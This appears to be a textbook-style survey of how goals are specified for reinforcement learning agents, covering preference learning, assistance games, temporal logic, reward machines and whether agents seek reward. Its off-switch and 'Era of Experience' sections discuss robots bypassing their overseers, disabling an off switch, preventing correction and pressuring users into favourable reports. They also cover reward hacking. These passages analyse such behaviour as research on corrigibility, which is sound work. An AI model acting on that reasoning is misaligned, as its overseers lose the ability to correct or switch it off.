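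One way to rule out the zero reward is to compare how probable the person's behaviour is under each candidate reward. Researchers often assume that a person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Suppose β is 2 and one candidate reward gives two actions values of 1 and 0. Under that reward, the person picks the first action 88% of the time. Under the zero reward, the person picks each action half the time. Picking the first action three times in a row then has a probability of 0.68 under the candidate reward and 0.125 under the zero reward, so those choices favour the candidate by a factor of more than five.

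The scale of the reward is also ambiguous, because doubling the reward changes these probabilities exactly as doubling β does. The program therefore cannot distinguish a person who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from one who cares less and chooses carefully.

Even flawless behaviour can leave the goal unclear. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The structure so far is two blocks high. If the target is an L, the next block can go on top or at the side, but the other shape requires one at the side. Suppose the robot is 75% sure of the L when the person places a block at the side. A perfect builder would always do this for the other shape, and half the time for the L. The robot's confidence in the other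 shape therefore rises from 0.25 to

(0.25 × 1) / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns a higher probability to the L and completes it. A block on top would also have led it to infer the L, so the person could not have gotten the robot to build the other shape.

A robot can also learn what people want from how they have left a room. Shah describes a version of inverse reinforcement learning that uses only the present state of the world. An unbroken vase on a table is evidence that people have taken care not to knock it over, because vases break easily and stay broken. To draw this conclusion, the robot needs to know how easily vases break.

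People's behaviour also depends on their surroundings. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the concern that an AI system may change its environment so much that the reward it inferred no longer applies. This is a version of the earlier problem of a reward failing in a second house.

### Asking people to choose

Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. It is often easier to find people who can say which of two video clips, or which of two answers from a chatbot, is better. Preference learning fits a reward to such choices, usually with a formula that economists and psychologists had already used to describe how people choose. If R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards in two clips, then

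probability of choosing the first = 1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

With totals of 3 and 2, the difference is 1 and the probability is about 73%. A difference of 3 raises it to 95%, and equal totals give 50%. The formula assumes that people make more mistakes when the clips' total rewards are close, and that only the difference in reward influences their choices.

The rewards are unknown at first, so a reward model, typically a neural network, starts by assigning arbitrary ones. Training adjusts the model until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The agent then learns from the model's rewards by ordinary reinforcement learning.

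Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized this method in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which they trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) credits the approach with letting people correct the reward when an agent discovers an exploit. For instance, a person who saw the *CoastRunners* boat circling in the lagoon could prefer clips in which it raced. OpenAI later used the same choice formula in training ChatGPT.

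In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted that people simply compare the rewards collected in each clip. They describe one clip that ends just before a speeding car hits a brick wall, and another in which a car escapes a likely crash but scrapes the wall. The second clip has the lower total reward because of the scrape, yet most viewers would presumably prefer it.

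Their alternative is that people judge the quality of the decisions. They measure this by regret, the expected return lost by taking actions worse than the best ones available. If chance plays no part,

regret = value at the start − (reward collected + value at the end)

where both values assume the best possible behaviour from that point on. Suppose every step has a reward of −1 and the agent starts five steps from its goal. After two steps towards the goal it is three steps away, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps in the wrong direction it is seven steps away, and the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips collect −2, so the standard formula predicts an even split. With the difference in regret in place of the difference in reward, the formula predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

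To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a simulated delivery van and told them what each outcome was worth in dollars. They analysed 1,812 choices by 50 people. The geometric mean probability assigned to the choices people made was about 57% under the regret model, compared with 54% under the summed-reward model and 50% for guessing. The regret model fits better, but neither predicts individual choices well. Both models produced rewards that led to nearly perfect driving when there was enough data, but the regret model did so more often when there was little.

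Another weakness of the summed-reward model is that, when two clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally and leaves the predicted choice unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from people's choices whether each step is worth −1 or +1. This matters because an agent that receives −1 per step hurries to the goal, while one that receives +1 stays away from it forever.

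A year later, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when people judge decisions but the reward model is trained as if they were adding up rewards. The model then learns an estimate of each action's advantage, which is the same quantity that ideal shaping gives as a reward, so a perfect estimate would do no harm.

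Real estimates are slightly off, and small errors add up when an agent can repeat them. If the estimates around some loop of moves add up to just above zero, the agent can earn unlimited reward by repeating the loop and never finishing. If every loop has a total below zero, the agent will end the task even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this use of the estimate with taking the action rated highest. The two gave different results in only 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and in 73 of those the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better. This may explain why preference learning works despite a poor model of people, but a designer cannot easily tell in advance which way the errors will push the agent. Including clips that continue past the end of a task, with a reward of zero there, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

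### Reading the designer's reward as evidence

An agent can also treat a written reward as evidence of what the person who wrote it wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind. The agent therefore relies on the written reward in those environments and stays uncertain about the intended reward in others.

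In one example, Alice wants her robot, Rob, to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She tests her reward on maps with grass and dirt, and it works. Rob then encounters lava, which was not in her tests. Her reward does not penalize lava, so a robot that took the reward literally might drive into it.

Rob instead considers which true rewards would explain the reward Alice wrote. If she had wanted him on the grass, the reward she wrote would have produced bad behaviour on her own maps, so that is unlikely. But her maps had no lava, so the reward she wrote would have worked equally well on them whether she hates lava, loves it or doesn't care. It therefore doesn't change what Rob believes about lava.

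Rob also has to act sensibly under this uncertainty. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses lava once, and the detour takes 10 steps. Rob assigns equal probability to three possible values for crossing lava.

| True value of crossing lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| +20 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
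| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

If Rob judges each route by its average reward, he drives through the lava, just as he would if he had no doubts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot judge each route by its worst case, which favours the detour.

In their simulations, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did well even without a lava detector, using only 50 raw measurements for each square. Results were worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target. The method also helped with a simple kind of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed on Alice's maps but disagreed on new ones. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognized.

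The drawback of this caution is that the same reasoning makes Rob avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that he ask Alice about it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives Alice another way to help. She writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the program treats them all as evidence about a single true reward, so she doesn't have to find one formula that works everywhere.

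In this simple model of Alice's mistakes, she may choose a somewhat worse reward than she could have, but her errors have no pattern. Most of Booth and colleagues' participants, however, made the same mistake of forgetting that rewards accumulate, which suggests that the agent needs a more realistic model of designers' mistakes.

A second danger is that the true reward may not be among the candidates. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studied a robot whose model of a person's preferences leaves out something the person cares about. The robot continues to take wrong actions some of the time, however long it observes the person.

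### Assistance games and the off switch

In an **assistance game**, a person and an agent act in the same world and share one reward, but only the person knows what it is. Alan Fern and colleagues described such problems in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and others developed them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The agent learns about the reward while it helps, and the person can choose actions partly to teach the agent.

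Teaching solves the block-building problem. A person who wanted the L, and knew the robot was trying to infer this, would put the next block on top, because only the L allows that move. A robot that expects people to think this way can infer from a block placed at the side that the person wants the other shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning is enough whenever the person has a distinguishing action for each goal. But the two sides have to understand each other: in a related setting where people's actions serve as a code, Hadfield-Menell found that performance could be arbitrarily bad if the robot decoded them wrongly.

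Uncertainty about the reward can also give an agent a reason to let people switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot assigns a 60% probability to its action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% probability to its being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows what she wants will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

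The robot gains from waiting because it learns from the person's decision. If she reaches for the switch, the action is probably bad, and a robot whose only objective is her benefit has no reason to stop her. Even a robot that is 99% confident the action is good gains slightly from waiting, which is worth 9.9 compared with 9.8 for acting at once, but a robot that is certain gains nothing.

The argument depends on the person deciding well. If she makes the wrong decision 40% of the time in the first case, waiting is worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. In the second case, the robot does better by bypassing her if she errs more than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think bypassing the person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But the robot relies on its own estimates of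 the person's reliability and of its chance of being wrong, so an overconfident robot would bypass a competent adult too.

The argument can also fail if the robot can learn what the person wants from another source, because it might then disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself. A designer cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a person with limited rationality who signals her preferences to the robot. Here too, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

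A more basic objection is that the person may have no single reward to discover. *The Specification Trap* distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function someone has from uncertainty about whether they have one at all. Assistance games model only the first kind. If someone's values cannot be measured on a common scale, as Ruth Chang's work suggests, an agent that keeps gathering evidence may settle on a ranking the person never held.

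### Assistance on a larger scale

For years, researchers studied assistance games with around ten possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about the reward quickly requires too much computation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house in a version of *Minecraft*. Both players receive a reward of +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

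PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly, learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and drew penalties, so it stopped guessing. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero with a network that predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and uses these predictions in its search. The researchers tested both assistants with a simulated person on houses that had not appeared in training.

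| Builder | Share of house completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated person alone | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| With PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| With AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27% |

In a further study with real people, AssistanceZero significantly reduced the number of actions participants needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

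This is good evidence that assistance games can work with a very large number of goals. But each goal was a fixed arrangement of blocks that the person could see in full, and few people know what they want from an assistant that completely. The method also needs an accurate model of how people act. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs partly by imitating human players, and they warn that an assistant with a wrong model of how people communicate could do badly with real users.

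Theoretical work is also reducing the computation needed to find good strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a person and an assistant who interact repeatedly. Their total reward comes close to a guaranteed fraction of what the best joint strategy, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

### Rewards that users adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton made a different proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 book chapter. They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, and point out that many measurements could serve as rewards, such as exam results, profits and heart rates. No single measurement would make an agent do whatever its user wants, so they suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might depend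 on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward in response. This resembles Singh and colleagues' optimal reward problem, with the user's satisfaction as the objective and the combined measurements as the reward the agent learns from. A little feedback could then guide a lot of learning. In a podcast, Silver applied the idea to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips covers the world with them. He argued that the machine would change course once the paperclips began to upset people, if its reward responded to human distress. He added that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

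Steven Byrnes's central objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) is that adjusting the combination does not help if every available combination is dangerous. A capable agent rewarded for steps could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Including the user's satisfaction in the reward gives the agent another number to exploit, since it could pressure the user into giving good reports.

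Byrnes accepts that designers can currently fix such faults by switching the agent off and changing the reward, as OpenAI could have done with its boat. He expects this to stop working once agents plan well enough to foresee the correction and prevent it. He argues that shorter-term goals would reduce the danger but would also sacrifice the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton want. He says he has no solution, though he thinks one probably exists.

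The disagreement depends partly on whether feedback reaches the agent in time. Silver's remedy assumes that users notice a problem while it is still small, report it honestly and remain able to do so. That is reasonable for a fitness coach that sets too many push-ups, but much less so for an agent that can hide what it is doing or control the reports. Armstrong and colleagues also show that an agent learning its reward as it acts may influence what it learns, like a child who picks which parent to ask for career advice.

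An assistance game offers some protection here, because the agent's reward depends on what the person wants, which a forced "good" does not change. But the agent has to recognize that the report was forced. If its model of people treats every "good" as sincere, it will take a forced one as evidence that it is doing well.

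## Specifying tasks in logic, automata and language

A reward function learned from people still assigns numbers to steps. A designer can instead specify what should happen over a whole run and let a program derive the rewards. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue for this approach by comparing a reward function to a computer program that takes the environment as input and outputs the agent's policy. A good program works on every input, but designers often have to change a reward function when the environment changes.

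Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a sterile tray to an operating theatre without letting it touch anything. One route goes through a narrow doorway, where the tray always brushes the frame once. The other follows a corridor that is clear half the time and otherwise so crowded that the tray bumps into people ten times.

| Route | Chance of no contact | Average number of contacts |
|---|---|---|
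| Doorway | 0 | 1 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 5 |

A penalty for each contact favours the doorway, however large the penalty is. But the hospital should prefer the corridor, because one contact ruins a sterile tray and nine more make it no worse. If the crowded corridor caused one contact instead of ten, its average number of contacts would fall to 0.5 and the same penalty would favour it. The hospital's requirement is the same in both cases, but the penalty favours the right route only in the second.

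In an example from Littman and colleagues, one action passes through a bad state once on the way to the goal. A second action has a better chance of avoiding bad states altogether, but if the agent slips, it gets stuck in one forever. With a discount of 0.8, being stuck forever counts as five visits (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5). If the goal is worth 1 and the chance of slipping is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 per visit makes the agent choose the second action. If the chance of slipping is 0.3, no penalty makes the agent choose it.

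Penalizing only the first contact solves the problem. The agent then receives one penalty for taking the doorway and half a penalty on average for taking the corridor. The state has to include whether a contact has already happened, the kind of memory that Alice gave Bob. Littman and colleagues' program adds this memory automatically when the task is stated in logic.

### Always, eventually and until

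Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for describing how a run unfolds over time. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for checking the behaviour of computer systems. It starts from propositions, such as "the robot is on the stairs", which are true or false at each step, and uses three operators to turn them into statements about whole runs. In the formulas below, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and".

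| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p is true at every step from now on | G upright: keep the pole balanced |
| F p (eventually) | p is true now or at some later step | F hilltop: get the car to the top of the hill |
| p U q (until) | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that | ¬fire U flag: reach the flag without entering the fire |

Suppose the owners of a robot vacuum cleaner want it to clean the living room and then return to its charger, to stay out of the nursery until the baby is awake, and never to go on the stairs. In LTL, this becomes

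F(cleaned ∧ F charging) ∧ (¬nursery U awake) ∧ G ¬stairs

The agent tries to maximize the probability that its run satisfies the formula. The designer doesn't have to decide how many points a clean floor is worth, and can reuse the formula in another house because it doesn't include the layout.

The middle part of the formula has two consequences that the parents may not expect. "Until" requires the baby to eventually wake, so if the baby sleeps forever, the robot fails even if it never enters the nursery. The ban also ends for good the first time the baby wakes, so the robot may go in during the next nap. The parents probably meant G(asleep → ¬nursery), where the arrow means "if … then". A ban also ends for good in one of Littman and colleagues' grids, where the agent has to avoid blue squares until it reaches a red one. The agent goes round a blue wall to the red square, then straight through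 the wall to its next target.

Experts make such mistakes too. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the research in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. In surveys of students and researchers, the team found that people made the most errors when turning English into formulas, which is what a designer has to do.

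A formula is also either true or false of a run. Subramani and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot strictly rank three fixed courses of action in a deterministic environment. Like the plain instruction to reach the flag, ¬fire U flag doesn't distinguish standing still from walking into the fire, so an agent would take any gamble that might end at the flag. Once a hospital robot's tray has touched something, the robot gains nothing under its formula by avoiding the next person in the corridor. LTL also evaluates each run separately, so unlike a constrained objective, it cannot express a limit on an average.

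### Reward machines

A reward machine is a small automaton that records which stage of a task the agent has reached and gives out rewards accordingly. In an example from Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, an agent in an office building has to fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine for this task has two working stages:

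| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | The agent picks up coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | The agent reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Either | The agent steps on a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and gives no reward.

This reward is not Markov if the state is only the agent's square, because entering the office earns 1 with coffee and 0 without it. Adding the stage to the state makes the reward depend only on the current step. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes reward machines as compact representations of a run, since each stage shows how far the agent has advanced.

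The agent can also learn faster if its learning program can read the machine. Suppose the agent wanders into the office before it has found any coffee. Ordinary Q-learning records only that this step earned no reward. A program that can read the machine also works out that the same step would have earned 1 with coffee, and learns from that imagined experience. By the time the agent finds the coffee, it may already know the way to the office.

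Toro Icarte and colleagues compared this method with a baseline that knew the current stage but learned only from what had actually happened. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah-like robot earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. With imagined experience, it averaged nine laps in 1,000 steps. The baseline did no better than random behaviour, even after 30 million training steps and more than three days of computing. Since both agents had the same memory, the improvement came from sharing experience between stages. The method was much less effective when the robot had to reach one distant point and earned the large reward only there, because imagining a different stage rarely produced a reward.

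A third method trained a separate policy for moving from each stage to the next. It often learned faster at first but could settle on a worse solution. For example, the agent went to the nearest coffee machine even when a more distant one made the whole trip shorter. On the lap task, the agent ran at full speed into each turn and completed about six laps.

Someone also has to write the labelling function, which detects events such as "the agent picks up coffee" for the machine. Krug and Neider (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* that users have to do this by hand for each environment and task. Using a formula or machine in a new environment therefore takes some work even if the specification stays the same. If the labelling function mistakes tea for coffee, the machine will reward the agent for picking up tea. Krug and Neider's symbolic reward machines test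 the agent's ordinary observations directly instead of using separate labels, and they matched existing reward machine methods in their experiments.

Programs can translate LTL formulas into automata like these, but in the worst case the computation required grows doubly exponentially with the number of propositions. A finite automaton also cannot count without limit, so no reward machine can check that a robot has carried out exactly as many boxes as it brought in if that number can be arbitrarily large. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a neural network that predicts, from the run so far, whether the agent will satisfy the specification. The agent uses the network's internal features in place of the stage. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot, this did better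 than methods with an explicit automaton, and it also worked on a counting task. The proof that the features are sufficient assumes that different stages always have different chances of success.

### When finite experience is not enough

Suppose one floor never gives way, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of giving way at each step. A robot told to stay upright forever can succeed with certainty on the first floor but is certain to fail eventually on the second, because even a very rare event happens over an endless run. Yet after a thousand steps on each, the robot will almost certainly have observed no difference between them.

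Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an algorithm can guarantee it will probably learn a nearly optimal policy from a limited amount of experience if some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies the LTL formula. For every other LTL formula, no algorithm can guarantee this in all environments.

In their simplest example, an agent has to reach a goal by pressing one of two buttons. Each button usually does nothing. With a small probability p, one leads to the goal and the other to a dead end, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Until a button has had some effect, the agent can only guess. To be 90% sure of learning a nearly optimal policy, it needs at least

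log(0.2) / log(1 − p)

presses. That is about 160 when p is 0.01 and about 16,000 when p is 0.0001. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of presses chosen in advance is enough for every environment. With a discounted reward, by contrast, an agent that almost never reaches the goal soon has little to gain from the right button, so a wrong guess costs it very little. The long-run average reward has the same difficulty as LTL, which suggests that the problem comes from caring about the distant future as much as the present.

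Agents may still learn such tasks in practice despite the theorem, and designers can recover a guarantee by weakening the specification. Littman and colleagues let each operator expire at random, much as a discount factor can represent the chance that a run will end. If "always" has a 10% chance of expiring at each step, it lasts ten steps on average. The probability of staying upright until it expires is 1 on the safe floor and about 0.99999 on the other, so confusing the two floors lowers an agent's chance of success by only about 0.00001.

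But a robot could go on the stairs once a ten-step ban had expired. If the chance of expiry is one in 100,000, the ban lasts much longer, but the probability of staying upright on the bad floor falls to about 0.91, and the agent again needs a lot of experience to tell the floors apart. The designer hoped to avoid choosing numbers but still has to choose an expiry rate. Yang and colleagues conjecture that guarantees exist for a related family of relaxed formulas, which come closer to ordinary LTL as the designer adjusts a parameter.

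A designer can also set a time limit, for example by requiring the agent to stay off the stairs for the next 1,000 steps. Success or failure is then settled by the end of those steps, so the guarantee applies. Plain LTL needs a separate term for every step to express this, but other specification languages can write it concisely. Another option is to give the algorithm a lower bound on the probability of the rarest event, if the designer knows one. An agent given that p is at least 0.01 can calculate how long to keep pressing the buttons.

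### Goal states

A goal-conditioned agent receives a description of the desired state, such as coordinates or a picture, as an extra input. One policy can then pursue many goals, and a program can generate the reward by checking whether the agent has reached the goal. The designer doesn't need to know any logic. But a goal state specifies only where the agent should end up. A picture of a flag doesn't rule out crossing a neighbour's garden to reach it. Pictures can also include details that aren't part of the goal, such as the time on a clock in a photograph of a tidy kitchen.

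Several methods use goals as steps towards satisfying a formula. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, Işik and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on moving through a grid of letters, driving or walking between coloured zones, and reaching coloured regions with a robot arm. Some test formulas resembled those used in training and others did not. The ranges below cover the three settings with a single agent.

| Method | How it uses the formula | Success, familiar formulas | Success, unfamiliar formulas | Safety violations, endless tasks |
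|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Gives the policy whatever remains of the formula | 37–59% | 0–4% | Not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | Searches for a sequence of goals | 76–90% | 63–82% | 18–56% |
| DeepLTL | Gives the policy a sequence of subgoals | 83–98% | 70–95% | 3–37% |
| GenZ-LTL | Gives the policy only the current subgoal | 98–100% | 94–100% | 0–5% |

Guo and colleagues' own method, GenZ-LTL, breaks an unfamiliar formula into subgoals and handles them one at a time, so the policy rarely encounters anything new. It is the only one of the four methods that treats safety rules as hard constraints. The results on tasks the agents had not trained on are impressive, but the environments are simple. For example, the robot arm only has to touch regions of space and never has to grasp anything.

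### Plain-language instructions

Most people would rather tell a robot what to do than write a formula. Guo and colleagues call natural language flexible and intuitive but sometimes ambiguous. A language model can translate an instruction into a formal specification. *ARM-FM* (2025) gives a model a written task and a picture of the environment, and the model builds a reward machine that gives rewards for steps such as collecting a key or opening a door. The model also labels the stages in words, which helps the agent reuse skills in other tasks with similar stages.

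*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested six language models on 15 written requirements. First translations were correct about 75% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 100% by requirement. With five attempts each, all six models produced at least one correct formula for each of 12 requirements, but only two did for the hardest requirement. Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which formula is correct.

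*Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes a valid formula from the right one, and counts a translation as accurate only if it is equivalent to what the user intended. Its translator is meant for robots that have to interpret instructions on the spot, without a network connection or clarification from the user. If the parents say "until the baby is awake", such a robot has to decide whether the ban applies again at the next nap. The chatbots and coding agents that now take most written instructions usually act on them directly, so there is no formula to inspect.

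### The workshops on learning beyond rewards

Researchers interested in these alternatives have met since 2024 at the Reinforcement Learning Conference's annual *Workshop on Reinforcement Learning Beyond Rewards*. The 2024 call for papers included a topic called "Reward-Free Task Specification", which covered preferences, language, demonstrations, social constraints and safety. The call listed goal-conditioning under a separate topic and didn't mention temporal logic. At the 2025 workshop, speakers presented work on learning from language feedback with provable guarantees and on learning from several agents' demonstrations.

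The announcement for the 2026 workshop, held on 15 August, gives two reasons to look beyond rewards. Reward functions are hard to specify, and agents could learn a great deal from experience without rewards, as language models do from unlabelled text. The announcement adds that the field still lacks methods for doing this at scale. An agent trained this way might adapt quickly to a new task, but someone would still have to specify the task.

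### Comparing the forms

Researchers do not fully agree on which of these forms is most expressive. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they cannot express requirements on endless runs. Subramani and colleagues compared the forms by the rankings of policies each can produce, and proved that reward machines and LTL can each express tasks the other cannot. For example, a reward machine can give a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, while LTL can only classify each as a success or a failure.

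Advocates of formal logic often say it is easy to understand. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers that made this claim, none of which had tested it on people other than the authors. They then asked 62 people to check formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can also refer to exact times and measurements. Each formula restricted a team's moves in a game of capture the flag, and participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied it would win. They answered correctly 45% of the time. Half the formulas were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve formulas that allowed the team to lose, and rewriting the formulas as indented English made no significant difference.

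| Form | What it can express | How easily a person can check it | How easily an agent can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Degrees of success, as a sum over separate steps | The numbers are easy to read, but their combined effect is hard to foresee | Standard algorithms apply, though rare rewards slow them down |
| Temporal logic | Order, prohibitions and endless requirements, but no degrees of success | The meaning is exact, but people often misread it | Feedback is rare, and endless requirements have no general guarantee |
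| Reward machine | Stages, loops and different payments, but no unlimited counting | A small diagram is readable, but someone must also check the labels | Often fast, because stages can share experience |
| Goal state | Where to end up, but not how to get there | Easy, if the description shows only what matters | One policy can learn many goals |
| Plain language | Almost anything, including vague requests | Easy to read, but the agent may interpret it differently | Depends on the translator or on whatever judges the result |

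In most of these systems, the agent still learns from a reward. In Littman and colleagues' program, for example, the agent receives a reward of +1 when it satisfies the formula. The alternatives therefore do little to refute the reward hypothesis, but they let designers state the task without choosing the reward for each step themselves.

A formula can also be useful after training. *SPECOLA* (2026) uses signal temporal logic to examine simulated robots that have the same success rate, and can pick out the runs in which a robot froze or came close to breaking a rule. This helps researchers who run a robot from hundreds of starting positions and cannot watch every run.

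People who cannot read or write formulas may still recognise good behaviour. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that starts with up to millions of candidate formulas, shows the user example runs, and discards every formula that conflicts with the user's verdict. If each answer ruled out half the candidates, 20 answers would reduce a million formulas to about one. For the vacuum cleaner, the program could show a run in which the baby wakes and falls asleep again, and the robot then enters the nursery. The parents would reject this run, and the program would discard the formula with "until".

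## The reward used in training and the goal an agent learns

A robot can learn the wrong goal even if the parents choose exactly the right formula and a program computes every reward from it correctly. If the nursery was dark during every nap in training, a robot that stays out while the baby sleeps earned the same rewards as one that stays out while the room is dark. The parents will find out which robot they have at the first nap with the light on, because only the first will stay out.

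Researchers who say that an agent maximizes reward may be describing training, in which an algorithm keeps changing the policy so that it collects more reward. Or they may be claiming that the trained agent chooses its actions in order to get reward. The first claim is roughly true by design, but the second can be false even of an agent that collects a lot of reward.

### Turner's argument

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues against assuming that agents trained with reward learn to seek reward. He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that would reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. A trash-collecting robot of this kind would press the button that delivers its reward and leave the trash on the floor.

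The argument starts from what reward does to a policy. In the simplest methods that adjust the policy directly, each action leads to an update:

change in parameters = α × return × (direction that makes the chosen action more probable)

Suppose a robot that sees trash picks it up with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is its only parameter and starts at 0. The probability is then 0.5, and the direction in brackets is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the robot picks up the trash, and both the return and α are 1, then θ rises to 0.5 and the probability rises to 0.62. The reward was only a multiplier in this calculation. If an engineer then disconnected the reward, the robot would still pick up trash 62% of the time.

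Turner next argues that when a large network controls the robot, it is probably processing the trash, the can and the position of the robot's arm while the robot puts trash away, so the update strengthens those calculations. The update would also strengthen a calculation about reward if one were already helping to choose the action, but Turner sees no particular reason to expect that. A robot working in a blue room could equally well have started out putting trash away to see a blue wall as to get reward.

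A policy does not have to represent reward, and if it doesn't, it cannot be aiming at it. A robot trained to collect trash may later learn that pressing a button delivers its reward. Turner expects the robot to judge the button by the goals it already has. If it cares about collecting trash, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

Turner also concludes that designers should treat rewards as a schedule for building behaviour, because a reward does not measure how good an outcome is. Designers already use shaping rewards this way when they add a bonus for approaching a goal without considering the approach valuable in itself.

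The argument shows that an agent can collect reward without seeking it. Turner's prediction that agents will not mainly seek reward is less certain, because it depends on a guess about which calculations a network contains early in training. The *CoastRunners* boat does not settle whether agents mainly seek reward, since a policy that represented only targets and water would also have circled the lagoon. In a later post under the name TurnTrout, Turner distinguishes such reward hacking from seeking reward for its own sake.

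### Selection, convergence and planning

One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected animals for fitness without making them pursue it, and that selecting for reward also selects for anything that coincides with reward. If an agent is rewarded exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as strongly as one that seeks reward. Training does not disfavour the reward seeker either, so this reply does not rule it out.

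A second objection comes from theorems about learning. If an agent on a small board keeps trying every action in every state, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy. If a button in a far corner gave an enormous reward, its value would spread back from state to state until the agent went there from anywhere on the board. Turner answers that real agents cannot keep trying every action in every state, because an agent that did so would soon destroy itself. People, for example, do not cross the world for a drug they have never taken, even if it would be very rewarding.

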